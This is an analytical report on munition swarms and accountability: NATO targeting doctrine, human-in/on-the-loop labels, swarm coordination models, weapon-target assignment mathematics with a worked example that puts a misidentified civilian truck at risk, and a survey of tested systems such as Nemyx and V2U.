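# Command and Accountability When Swarming Munitions Arrange Their Own Attack

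## What is a munition swarm, and who normally decides what is struck?

A munition swarm is a group of munitions that exchange information and adjust their actions to one another without a human directing each one. Its members are often loitering munitions, which fly over an area, search or wait for a target, and destroy themselves in striking it. A single loitering munition can find and hit a target, but a group whose members share what they detect can also divide the targets, choose an order of attack, and change both in flight. An officer approves the mission, but no officer specifies in advance which munition will hit which target, or when.

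An attack's engagement pattern specifies which munitions strike each target, how many are used, and when and in what order they strike. In an ordinary air strike, people decide most of this pattern before take-off, and the crews decide the rest. In a swarm attack, software computes a large part of it after launch, using a procedure that engineers and commanders chose earlier. Military law and military organisation both presume that a person is behind such choices, so it matters which ones software makes.

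### Swarms, salvos and mass attacks

Armed forces have been slow to agree on what "swarm" means. NATO had no official definition in July 2022, when the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Germany, published *Defining the Swarm*. The article attributes the difficulty to people using the word for different purposes. Developers care about the level of autonomy, while a gunner under attack cares how many drones are coming and whether they move together, and cannot see what controls them. The article therefore proposes defining a swarm by its outward appearance, as several craft whose behaviour looks coordinated and serves an objective.

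That may suit the gunner, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know who decided on a strike. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) instead define a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, also requires internal coordination and suggests "proto-swarm" for an attack by many machines that lack it. The number of machines does little to settle whether a group is a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts accept a swarm of two, while others want at least 40. Their best counter-example to defining swarms by size is the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, where an external computer commanded all 1,218 drones.

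A salvo is the military version of the light show. Planners give each missile its coordinates, and the missiles launch together but do not communicate afterwards. If planners assign two missiles to one target and the first destroys it, the second still hits the wreck. The 13 crude drones that attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 were closer to a salvo than to a swarm. Some newspapers called it the first swarm attack in history, but Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* described the drones as "a loose formation". Drones controlled through one application are not necessarily a swarm either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out that an application can send commands to many drones at once without any drone communicating with its neighbours.

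Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web shows how large an attack people can coordinate among themselves. On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) attacked strategic bombers at four Russian airfields with small explosive drones, which its agents had smuggled into Russia in wooden cabins. These were first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, puts the number at roughly 100, reportedly with one pilot each. Tyshchenko's *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (2025) quotes the Ukrainian president's figure of 117 drones and "the corresponding number of drone operators", which is consistent with one pilot per drone but doesn't explicitly say so. The claim that 41 aircraft were destroyed comes only from the SSU itself, in *‘Spider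 Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*.

The timing of the attack was planned. Preparation took 18 months, the pilots gathered at a control point on the day, and the drones struck "at a predetermined moment", according to SSU's *June 1, 2025*. Machines did some of the work, though accounts differ on how much. The Lieber Institute article treats the operation as a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, the operators still picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its path after losing the radio link, recognise and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate by itself. Even on this second account, only the individual drones had autonomy. Neither article describes drones passing information to one another,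 which they would have to do to be a swarm.

### An ordinary strike, step by step

Without a swarm, a planned strike goes through six phases under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). The commander's decision and the assignment of forces come in phase four, and mission planning and execution in phase five. American doctrine follows much the same order and puts these steps in the same two phases (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018).

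The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, first approves broad classes of target and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and against whom troops may use force. The joint task force commander then states an intent, which sets out what the operation should achieve, in which circumstances and within which limits. Staff write this guidance into the targeting annex of the operation plan. The annex also names who holds "target engagement authority", the power to approve an attack. A commander may delegate this power further down if the plan permits.

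The next step is target approval. Intelligence staff identify, locate and describe objects and work out what each one does for the enemy. Operations staff and legal advisers check the candidates, and a validation board under the commander or a delegate accepts or rejects them. The written lists that result are a joint target list, a restricted list for lawful targets that may be attacked only under certain conditions, such as limits on the time or manner of attack, and a no-strike list.

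The legal advisers apply the law of armed conflict, and three of its principles recur in arguments about swarms. Distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives and protects civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive.

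Specialists then choose a weapon for each target, and certified analysts estimate the collateral damage. The estimate depends on the type of weapon and on the method and time of the attack, so a late change to any of these can make it out of date. The commander uses this advice to rank the targets and approve a joint prioritised target list, which is a formal order to the air, land and maritime commands. Each command receives its own extract. In American practice, according to a reservation that the United States attached to the NATO doctrine, the approved list goes back to the air operations centre, where staff build the master air attack plan and decide who does what.

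Allocation in the narrow sense means assigning particular munitions to particular targets. Staffs and crews do this late in the process, during mission planning, and the assignments are set out in an order such as the air tasking order, which gives air units their missions. Timing varies with the kind of target. A scheduled target is attacked at a fixed time, while an on-call target has a planned attack but no set time, because the commander expects to locate it later. For a target that turns up during the current day's operations, staff use a faster procedure called dynamic targeting.

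The people who launch the weapon make the last check before impact, and must apply the guidance, the rules of engagement and the law to the facts in front of them. Afterwards, intelligence staff estimate the damage, analysts document any collateral damage, and the commander hears advice on whether to strike again or take the target off the list. NATO requires formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them, especially for target development and the commander's decision. Both phases come before anyone assigns a particular bomb to a particular building.

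An ordinary strike is therefore the work of several people. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli emphasise that an analyst who nominates one target and passes over another has already narrowed the commander's choices. NATO excludes close combat and self-defence from the formal targeting sequence, and a drone pilot in a trench who spots a gun and attacks it within a minute does so without a validation board. In both settings, though, a person matches the weapon to the target, whether on a planning sheet or by steering the drone.

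### The decisions that a swarm can take over

A swarm has no part in early steps such as the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the legal review. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli place its contribution at the level of "tactical control", the military term for the detailed, usually local direction of movements to carry out a task. They write that once people have chosen the objectives and launched the swarm, one could argue that it exercises tactical control over its own members. In 2020 they also wrote that military swarms were not yet operational, but that is out of date, since Ukrainian forces now make growing use of coordinated autonomy.

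Discussions of "the decision to strike" often treat three decisions as one: which objects may be attacked, which munition attacks which object, and when. The table lists them separately for a missile salvo, for Spider's Web and for a munition swarm with wide freedom.

| Attack | Which objects are open to attack | Which munition goes to which object | When each strike falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvo at fixed coordinates | Commander, through an approved list | Planners, before launch | Planners, before launch |
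| Operation Spider's Web | Planners chose the airfields and the kind of aircraft; operators picked final targets on screen | Reportedly one pilot for each drone | Planners set the common moment; pilots flew the approach |
| Munition swarm | Commander, by a list of objects or by a type of object within an area | Software, in flight | Software, within a time window from the commander |

Suppose a commander approves six military trucks on a stretch of road as targets and sends eight loitering munitions. The software might assign each truck to the nearest munition with a suitable warhead; Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention proximity and payload as typical criteria. The munition sent to the first truck misses, so another that was heading for the fourth truck turns back to attack the first. The fourth truck drives on for three minutes and is passing a row of houses when a munition strikes it. Every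 object struck was on the approved list, but the swarm changed which munition attacked which truck and when, and this changed the danger to the people in the houses.

With half as many munitions, four for six trucks, allocation also determines which two trucks survive. That means choosing which targets have priority, and in the NATO sequence the commander makes that choice by signing a ranked list. A commander can keep control of it by giving the swarm a ranking before launch. Without one, priority depends on whatever the software optimises, perhaps distance or fuel. The swarm can also take over part of the damage assessment. If one munition reports that a truck is burning and the others therefore spare it, the swarm has assessed a strike and acted on the result before any analyst has seen an image.

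How much of this a given system does depends on its design. People can forbid reallocation, fix the order of attack or require approval for each strike. They can also give the software a larger share of the decision by supplying a description ("air-defence launchers in this box before 14:00") instead of a list, so that onboard recognition determines which objects match. The swarm's bounds are the limits that people set before launch on area, time, type of target, number of strikes and conduct after a loss of contact. Within these bounds, the munitions follow a coordination rule, the procedure for turning their separate observations into joint action. The Lieber Institute article stresses that engineers and commanders fix this rule long before the swarm flies, and that doing so also fixes where human judgement can enter.

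### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control are based on one operator controlling one weapon. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody needs to intervene after activation. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons uses different categories, which Just Security roughly matches to these terms. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon has one on the loop. An autonomous weapon, which "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", matches what most people mean by out of the loop. Israel's Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early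 1990s, arguably met that definition.

Even for single weapons, the labels describe how a weapon is used as much as the machine itself, since the hardware would be the same under either label. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop.

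The labels are even less adequate for a group of munitions, because they cover how targets are selected but not how they are distributed among the munitions. In the six-truck example, an operator who views all six trucks on a screen and approves them with one command is in the loop. An operator who assigns each munition to a particular truck is also in the loop, but only this second operator has decided the allocation. If the first operator instead only watches, with a button to abort, the label changes to "on the loop" even though the allocation software runs exactly as before.

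Ekelhof and Persi Paoli trace the gap to the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons, which has mostly concerned one operator with one or a few weapons. They call direct control of a swarm's individual members impossible and counterproductive, and conclude that control must shift to the group as a whole. "Impossible" is too strong for a group of three drones, and they write elsewhere that the difficulty grows with size. But even in a small group, the more the operator steers by hand, the less the group gains from coordinating itself.

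Group targets also make it harder to tell whether a person or the weapon chose the target, which is the question the labels were meant to answer. Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft has found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The munitions could now search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, and formally a human would still have selected the group. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The version then in force had no test for when a scattered formation stops being the target that the operator chose.

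## How does an attack take a form that no officer wrote?

A munition swarm can work out its allocation in one onboard computer, in several, or in no single place. The location affects how well the swarm copes with jamming and losses, and limits what investigators can find out afterwards. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four models of coordination for military robots, ranging from a single planner to a group whose members simply react to one another. The article doesn't discuss records, but one can infer from each model what a record could contain. Under all four, data that a munition hasn't transmitted before its strike are probably lost with it.

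### Four models of coordination

Under centralised control, every munition reports what it detects to one planner, which gives each munition its task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, except that in a robot swarm the planner is one of the robots. A single computer allocates the tasks and has the incoming reports, the options it compared and the orders it issued, so one log could in principle show why munition 5 went to truck 3. According to Scharre's article, central planning reaches a good-enough solution quickly. But it needs a lot of bandwidth, because all the data must travel to the planner and the orders must travel back.

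An enemy who destroys the planner can cripple the whole group. Designers can provide for a successor, such as the robot with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. The log is then split among the successive planners, and the part held by a planner that crashed may be missing. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists would not call a centrally planned group a swarm, but this report includes such groups because their planner is not a person.

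Hierarchical control adds squad leaders. A higher-level controller might give the northern launchers to one squad and the southern ones to another, and each squad leader picks a munition for each launcher. The higher-level controller's log would show which squad received the northern launchers, but only the squad leader's log would show why a particular munition struck a particular launcher. Instructions take longer to reach every munition as the group grows, so the model is said to work best in small groups. Verbruggen calls the model centralised, while Scharre in one passage counts "squad commanders" as a form of decentralised control.

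In coordination by consensus, the munitions allocate targets among themselves by vote or auction. In a vote, each member sends out its preferred option and the group adopts the one with the most support. In an auction, each munition calculates how much it would add by attacking a given target and sends that figure to the others as a bid. The highest bidder gets the target. Scharre suggests this model for groups with weak but working radio links. No single member can assign targets, but if all messages arrive, every member ends up with the same list of assignments. The record consists of the messages, which any member or ground station within range could store. The stored copies may differ, because a munition that missed a message has a different list from its neighbours.

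Emergent coordination needs no messages. Each munition reacts to what it observes of the others, as birds in a flock do, or to changes the others have made to their surroundings. Zoologists call the second mechanism stigmergy, a term coined in the 1950s for the way termites build. In an attack, a burning truck could be such a change, if later munitions recognise the fire and fly on to something else. No computer ever holds a list of assignments, so investigators would have to infer the allocation from the wrecks and any sensor data the munitions transmitted. There might be very little of that data, since a swarm is most likely to rely on emergent coordination when its radio links have failed.

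Emergent behaviour, in the strict sense, is group behaviour that arises from interaction among the members and is not written in any one member's instructions. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, traces the military interest in it to complexity science, which studies systems of many parts that act at once and whose overall behaviour nobody can simply predict from what the system did before. Hälterlein argues that a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their adaptability. He bases this on a close reading of public documents, including military papers and manufacturers' statements, which are good evidence of how armed forces imagine swarms but weaker evidence of how any particular swarm behaves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli make the narrower claim that engineers know what each robot can do because they designed it, but that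 predicting the group becomes extremely difficult once the robots coordinate by reacting to one another.

Soldiers carried out attacks that no officer had planned long before robots existed. Scharre gives the example of the airborne landings in Normandy in 1944, when a scattered drop wrecked the detailed Allied plans and small groups of paratroopers fought from wherever they had landed. The Germans found them nearly impossible to counter. Scharre suggests that guidance for such a force can be as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". Taken literally, that instruction includes civilians. A paratrooper can use his own judgment to exempt them, but a munition has only the exceptions that its designers and commanders built in.

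Real designs may mix the models. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli treat how commands reach the swarm and how its members coordinate as separate choices, so a swarm could share data by consensus and still follow a leader's route. Scharre adds that a swarm could change models between phases of an operation, using bandwidth while it is available and deciding locally when it is not. An attack might therefore begin with one planner and a complete log, then, after jamming, end with munitions reacting to smoke.

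### The value of one more munition

Whichever computer makes the assignment needs a way to compare the options. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning decisions, have studied this comparison since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) defines the task as distributing weapons to minimize the total expected value of the surviving targets. The inputs are each target's value, the number of weapons of each type, and the probability that one weapon of a given type destroys a given target.

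Suppose that a target has value V, that each munition destroys it with probability p, and that n munitions are already heading for it. If hits and misses are independent, the target survives all n with probability (1−p)^n. One more munition makes a difference only if the target is still standing, and then destroys it with probability p. Its expected contribution is therefore

V · p · (1−p)^n

Each additional munition at the same target adds less than the one before. A simple allocation rule therefore assigns the next munition to the target where it adds the most, then recalculates and repeats. Ahuja and colleagues call this the maximum marginal return algorithm. It finds the best possible allocation if all the weapons are identical, and otherwise only approximates it.

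The formula's assumption of independence does not hold if a truck is a decoy or stands behind a wall, because a second munition will probably fail for the same reason as the first. The basic objective also has no term for civilian harm, so a family beside target B does not affect the calculation unless someone adds a term or a constraint. Ahuja and colleagues mention several possible constraints, such as a maximum number of weapons per target, but these too concern weapons and targets.

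The eight munitions and six trucks in the earlier example allow 1,679,616 different assignments, even before anyone considers timing, so an officer could hardly write them all out by hand. The general problem is also hard for computers. It is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. In 2003 the most capable exact method that Ahuja and colleagues tested needed about 16 hours for 80 weapons and 80 targets, while their approximate method handled up to 200 of each within seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov have since proposed a much faster approach in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*. When software uses an approximation, two methods can produce different attacks from the same order. The attack can also vary when assignments tie, because something as trivial as a serial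 number may determine which munition goes where.

Ahuja and colleagues tested their methods on random numbers because real data are classified. Their results therefore show how fast the algorithms run, but are little help in predicting how a real attack would unfold. They also studied the static version of the problem, in which all weapons attack in a single stage. In the dynamic version, some weapons attack, the software assesses the result, and the remaining weapons get new assignments. *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, by Hosein and Athans, studies this version for a defender who divides interceptors among incoming missiles in successive stages.

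*Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) reviews the related problem of how best to use information about earlier shots when choosing the next target. It treats the shooting as a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice depends on the current situation, and the choice and chance together determine the next situation. The solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation that might arise. An officer who approves a policy therefore approves many possible attacks, only one of which will take place.

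### Three munitions and a misidentified truck

Three identical munitions approach three vehicles, each munition with a 0.5 probability of destroying whatever it attacks. Vehicles A and B are military targets with values of 10 and 6. C is a civilian truck, but the recognition software has misclassified it as a target worth 4. The officer's order allows attacks on military vehicles in the area, and the software uses the formula above. The table gives the expected contribution of each successive munition against each vehicle.

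| Vehicle | One munition | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 10) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| B (value 6) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C (civilian, wrongly valued at 4) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Munition 1 goes to A, where it contributes 5. Munition 2 goes to B, where it adds 3, because it would add only 2.5 at A. Munition 3's best remaining options are A, where it would add 2.5, and C, the civilian truck, where it would add 2. It joins munition 1 in attacking A, so the truck avoids attack by a margin of half a point.

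If the software can revise the plan in flight, munition 3's target depends on whether munition 1 destroys A. Munition 1 reaches A while munition 2 is still on its way to B. If munition 1 destroys A, munition 3 would add 1.5 as the second munition at B or 2 as the only one at C, so the software sends it to C. If munition 1 misses, munition 3 would add 5 at A, so it stays on course. Munition 1 hits half the time, so under the same order and rules the swarm attacks C, the civilian truck, in half of all runs and destroys it in a quarter.

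The allocation software works correctly in every run. The only error is the label on C, and that error was already present when the original plan spared the truck. Reallocation raises the total expected value destroyed, as the software counts it, from 10.5 to 11.5, but the extra point comes entirely from C. The expected damage to A and B is 10.5 either way, so in this example allowing reallocation produces no military gain and puts a civilian truck at risk.

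The order of arrival matters too. Suppose munition 2 reaches B before munition 1 reaches A. If munition 2 misses, B is worth 3 to munition 3, more than C is. Munition 3 now goes to C only if the strikes on A and B both succeed, so the chance of an attack on the truck falls from a half to a quarter. A headwind that delays munition 1 could cause this change.

Communication failures also change the attack. If all links fail before the allocation and no munition can observe the others, each one chooses a target as if it were alone. Each calculates 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so all three go to A. They destroy it with a probability of seven in eight and leave B and C untouched. If the links fail later, and munition 3 never receives the report that A is destroyed, it flies into the wreck and the truck, C, escapes. Lost messages save the truck in both cases, but only because of the numbers in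 the example. If the software had valued the truck at 12, a complete loss of links would have sent all three munitions to it.

A central planner could produce the same attack by doing the whole calculation on one computer. In a decentralised auction, all three munitions would bid 5 for A, and a tie-break would give it to munition 1. The remaining two would then bid for B, and the last would join the attack on A. If all messages arrive, the auction leads to the same allocation as the planner, and the same later diversion to C. Scharre warns that the actions of an entirely decentralised swarm may not be predictable in advance, but here a central planner is just as likely as the swarm to attack the truck, because the uncertainty comes from whether munition 1 hits.

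Decentralisation does add another source of variation. As Verbruggen points out, members of the swarm act on local information, so two munitions may work from different pictures of the same road. Decentralisation also affects what investigators can learn about C. A planner's log would contain the comparison between 1.5 and 2 and the false label that gave the truck a value. After an auction, the bids might survive, but a bid of 2 doesn't show why the software classified the truck as a target. After emergent coordination, investigators might find only a burnt-out truck and no evidence of what led the munition to it.

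### Who supplies the numbers

People determine much of this attack without writing it. They set the value of A at 10 and B at 6, estimated p, chose the formula and allowed reallocation. Different people may have made these choices years apart, and the officer who approves the mission may see only some of them.

The estimate of p helps to determine which vehicles the swarm attacks. With p at 0.7, a second munition at A adds 2.1, while a first munition at C adds 2.8, so the original plan includes C, the civilian truck, before anything has happened in flight. The plan changes when p rises above 0.6, because a higher p makes a second munition at A more likely to be redundant. If engineers raised their estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 after new trials, C would become a planned target although nobody had changed the order or the target values.

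Setting target values means translating military language into numbers. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a robot swarm ordered to go to an area and look for "red things", which it can do only after a programmer has defined what counts as a red thing. Similarly, an order to put an air-defence battery out of action requires someone to decide whether the radar is worth twice as much as a launcher or five times as much. A commander might answer that it depends on what the aircraft following the swarm are going to do, but the figure has to be set before launch.

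More generally, people can state the goal as a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and leave the swarm to choose the actions with the best score. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe one such proposal in a NATO publication, where the goal was to minimise the damage that fast attack craft could do to a ship. Scharre suggests that a controller could also steer a swarm in flight by changing its preferences, with simulated "pheromones" that make targets attractive and threats repellent. In the example, a controller who raised the value of B would draw munitions towards it, but would still not choose which munition attacked B or when.

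### Policies learned by training

An engineer wrote the coordination rule in the example, but engineers can also produce one by training. In reinforcement learning, software runs through many simulated engagements, receives a score for each result, and gradually adjusts its internal numbers so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. The result is again a policy, which converts what a munition senses and receives into an action. *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cooperative Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment in a Multiagent Engagement* (Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues, 2025) studies pursuers in two waves. The first wave pursues targets allocated in advance, and the second follows to help with those that survive.

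When people write a rule, they choose the comparison that the software makes, but a learned policy gets its comparison from training, for which people choose the score and the simulated engagements. If the score rewards destroyed vehicles and the simulation contains no civilian trucks, nothing in training discourages attacking one, even though no engineer wrote a rule that permits it. The policy may also behave oddly in other situations that the simulation left out, such as a road full of refugees.

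With a written rule, anyone who has the formula and the values can confirm that 2 is more than 1.5 and that munition 3 will therefore go to C. A trained network may have millions of internal numbers, and engineers can't point to one that means "prefer C to B". They can still test the network, for example by moving the truck in a simulation and running the policy again. This shows what the policy does in the cases they try, but it doesn't give them a general rule for other cases.

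When munitions are trained as a group, each one's policy adapts to the behaviour of the others. One munition may learn to hang back because the others often failed to destroy a target in training. The group then has a reserve that no engineer designed. This arrangement may fail if the munition later flies with fewer partners, or with partners that were trained differently.

A learned policy will still produce the same action from the same inputs every time if engineers freeze it after training and include no random choice. Investigators who have the software and a complete record of its inputs could replay the decision to attack C, but they could not easily state the reason for it in terms a commander would recognise. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that the "reasoning" of swarms may be fully alien to humans, which would hinder supervision during an attack and complicate changes to later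 deployments. This warning fits learned policies better than auctions, where people can read the bids.

The distinction between written and learned rules is not always sharp. The exact solution to a shoot-look-shoot problem follows from written mathematics, but it can be a table of situations and actions too large for any officer to read through. A single swarm can also use both kinds of rule. The software that mistook C for a target would probably be a trained image recogniser, while the rule that sent munition 3 there was one line of arithmetic.

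### What "no officer wrote it" can mean

The original plan in the example, with two munitions for A and one for B, is delegated but foreseeable. No officer wrote it, but anyone with the values, the hit probability and the formula could have worked it out before launch. Military staffs routinely delegate in this way, and using a computer for the arithmetic doesn't make the result less predictable. However, the officer would have seen the result before approving the mission only if someone had run the calculation and shown it to them.

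With reallocation, the attack is foreseeable only as a range of outcomes. Before launch, an analyst with all the inputs can say that munition 3 will end at A or at C, with equal probability if munition 1 strikes first. The analyst can't say which, because that depends on a hit that hasn't happened yet. An officer could still refuse the mission because of the possible outcomes. These become harder to list as munitions, targets and possible link failures multiply, and testers must determine whether trials can cover enough of them.

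An outcome is unforeseen if nobody considered it beforehand. If the staff believed that the area contained only A and B, their calculation would have shown munition 3 going to one of them and would not have included a strike on a civilian truck, even though the software followed its rule exactly. A learned policy can produce unforeseen outcomes even when the staff have identified every vehicle correctly, if nobody tested that arrangement of vehicles in simulation.

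Whether the attack on C is foreseeable therefore depends on what each person knows. An analyst who knows about the truck and its false label would expect the attack as one of two likely outcomes, while an officer whose briefing mentioned only two vehicles would be surprised. An engineer may not know about this truck but may have test results showing that the recognition software mistakes one civilian truck in fifty for a military one. With that figure and a rough count of the local traffic, the staff could have estimated the risk of such a strike before launch.

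## What have tested and fielded systems left to the machines?

The three munitions in the example picked vehicles under a broad order, divided the vehicles among themselves and revised that division in flight. The public record on the best-known systems contains no clear case of real munitions doing all of this in one attack. In the accounts that give any detail, a person usually chose the targets. Software then flew the munitions to those targets and sometimes assigned which munition went to which target.

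The record is thin and comes mostly from the press. The broadest survey, The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, is a 2026 reprint from The Economist. It covers Britain's Brimstone missile, Russia's V2U drone, an Israeli operation in Gaza, and two Ukrainian systems, Sine Engineering's Pasika and Swarmer's software. It attributes some claims to a manufacturer or a user and gives no source for others.

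The evidence is better for Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion that lets strike drones coordinate. A journalist watched one demonstration, described in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of Katrina Manson's article. The Pentagon also published video of a live-fire test, which the Polish site Chip.pl reported on. HuffPost Greece describes a plan to put Hivemind, an American program for flying drones without a pilot, on a long-range attack drone called LUCAS. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a Swedish test of a single munition under a programme called ALMA, drawing on another news report and on posts by the company that supplied the software.

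The table puts the same questions to each system. "Not reported" means that these accounts give no answer.

| System and occasion | Who chose the targets | Who made the allocation | Who set the timing | How many | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, salvo mode, in service | Not reported | Fixed rule: first missile to the top-ranked target, second to the next | The crew, by launching | Not reported | The Straits Times |
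| Israeli drones, Gaza, 2021 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The Straits Times |
| V2U, Russian attack drone | Not reported | Fixed order by wing colour; the next drone takes over after a miss | Each drone, by watching the one ahead | Not reported | The Straits Times, naming no source |
| Pasika, combat in Ukraine | Operator | Apparently the operator | Operator | Not reported | The Straits Times, from the maker and one user |
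| Swarmer, reported combat, 2025 | Operator, using a scout drone | Nothing to divide: two bombers, one target | Software, once the operator had a target | One scout, two bombers | The Straits Times |
| Nemyx, live-fire test in Florida | Operator | Software | Software | Three | Chip.pl and The Straits Times, from the maker and Pentagon video |
| Nemyx, demonstration in Maryland | Operator, who marked five points on one tank | Operator sent all five to one tank; who matched drones to points is not reported | Operator gave the start; software flew the approach | Five | InternetUA, from a journalist on the spot |
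| Hivemind on LUCAS, planned | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | HuffPost Greece |
| ALMA, Sweden, winter 2026 | Software, within limits that people set | Nothing to divide: one munition | Software | One | Tom's Hardware, largely from the maker |

An operator chose the group's targets in every one of these accounts that identifies who chose them. That holds for Pasika, Swarmer and both Nemyx events. Only one munition in the table demonstrably chose its own target, and it flew alone in the ALMA test.

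The groups were also small. The largest group whose size was reported in combat had three drones, two of which attacked, and the live-fire test in Florida also used three. Larger numbers have been reported only for trials. Swarmer says it has tested up to 25 drones together, and InternetUA reports that Auterion has controlled two swarms of 11 at once. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because mesh networks, in which drones relay data for one another, are hard to scale up.

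Small groups leave software little to decide. Three drones with one target each allow only six assignments, which an officer could write out in a minute. With two bombers and a single target, the only choices are the order in which they go and whether the second still attacks if the first succeeds. With 25 drones and two targets, there are more than 33 million assignments. The public knows little more than the number of drones used in the trials where nobody could have written the attack by hand.

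### Munitions that wait their turn

Brimstone, an anti-tank missile in British service for more than 20 years, shows how simple target allocation can be. A crew can fire several at once. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on, which keeps them from all striking the same tank. The Straits Times counts this among the simplest kinds of swarming, but it describes no exchange of information between the missiles, and without one they are closer to a salvo than a swarm. A missile needs no message from the others if it has its place in the sequence and can rank the targets it detects.

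A rule of this kind works as long as every missile has the same ranking. Suppose there are three tanks, each missile ranks only the tanks it can see, and a barn hides tank 1 from the second missile. Tank 3 is then second on that missile's list, so the missile attacks it. The third missile sees all three tanks and also attacks tank 3. No missile attacks tank 2, even though they all followed the rule. A rule based only on launch order also doesn't assign any missile to try again after a miss.

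V2U drones can reassign a target when one of them misses. Each drone has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. In The Straits Times' illustration, a red drone attacks the most important target and an orange one the second most important. If the orange drone detects that the red one has missed, it takes over the red one's target. Jamming alone can't break this emergent coordination, because the drones recognise each other's wings by camera rather than radio, though smoke or low sun might disrupt it.

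A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may take over that drone's target, causing the drones behind it to move up too. The article doesn't explain how, but one likely sequence starts when smoke hides the red drone from the orange drone's camera, and orange behaves as if red had failed. Orange moves up to the first target, which red has already destroyed. Yellow, which bases its moves on orange's, moves up to the second. The attackers have now used two drones on the first target and none on the third, and the second target was hit by a different drone and at a different time than planned.

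How often this happens, if it happens at all, is unknown. The article introduces the colours with the word "say", identifies no observer and gives no number of drones. It is better evidence of the kind of rule the V2U follows than of any particular attack. It also does not specify who ranks the targets. If a commander supplies the ranking before launch, the drones follow that commander's priorities, at least until one loses its place in the queue.

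### Targets that an operator marks

In Auterion's live-fire test at a National Guard base in Florida, three small drones carrying military plastic explosive destroyed three inflatable tanks. The Pentagon posted video of the test in January 2026. One soldier supervised the drones and, according to Chip.pl, gave general orders like a mission commander instead of steering with a joystick. The site says the test was probably the first documented lethal attack in which one person controlled several drones. Nobody was in the tanks, so "lethal" refers to the warheads.

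Nemyx runs as an application on each drone. The drones exchange messages and attack targets in order of priority. According to The Straits Times, the operator selects a target and the software does the rest, which leaves both allocation and timing to the machines. Accounts of the timing differ: Chip.pl describes a simultaneous attack, while The Straits Times describes hits "in quick succession". The timing hardly matters against three inflatable tanks, but reallocation depends on it, because a drone can respond to another's miss only if it strikes later.

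Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that when the swarm loses a drone, another automatically takes over its target. The Florida test was poorly suited to showing this because it had only three drones for three targets. A drone that took over another's target would have had to abandon its own, and none of the accounts mentions a lost drone. Chip.pl also reports the claim that each drone will continue its task after losing all contact with the operator. A takeover depends instead on the drones hearing, or at least seeing, what has happened to one another, and an enemy who jams the link to the operator may well jam the links between drones too.

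The demonstration in Maryland, which Bloomberg reported in August 2026, left less to the machines. Five quadcopters took off and formed a V. Their target was a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera, selected five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone then locked on to its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another with chalk charges.

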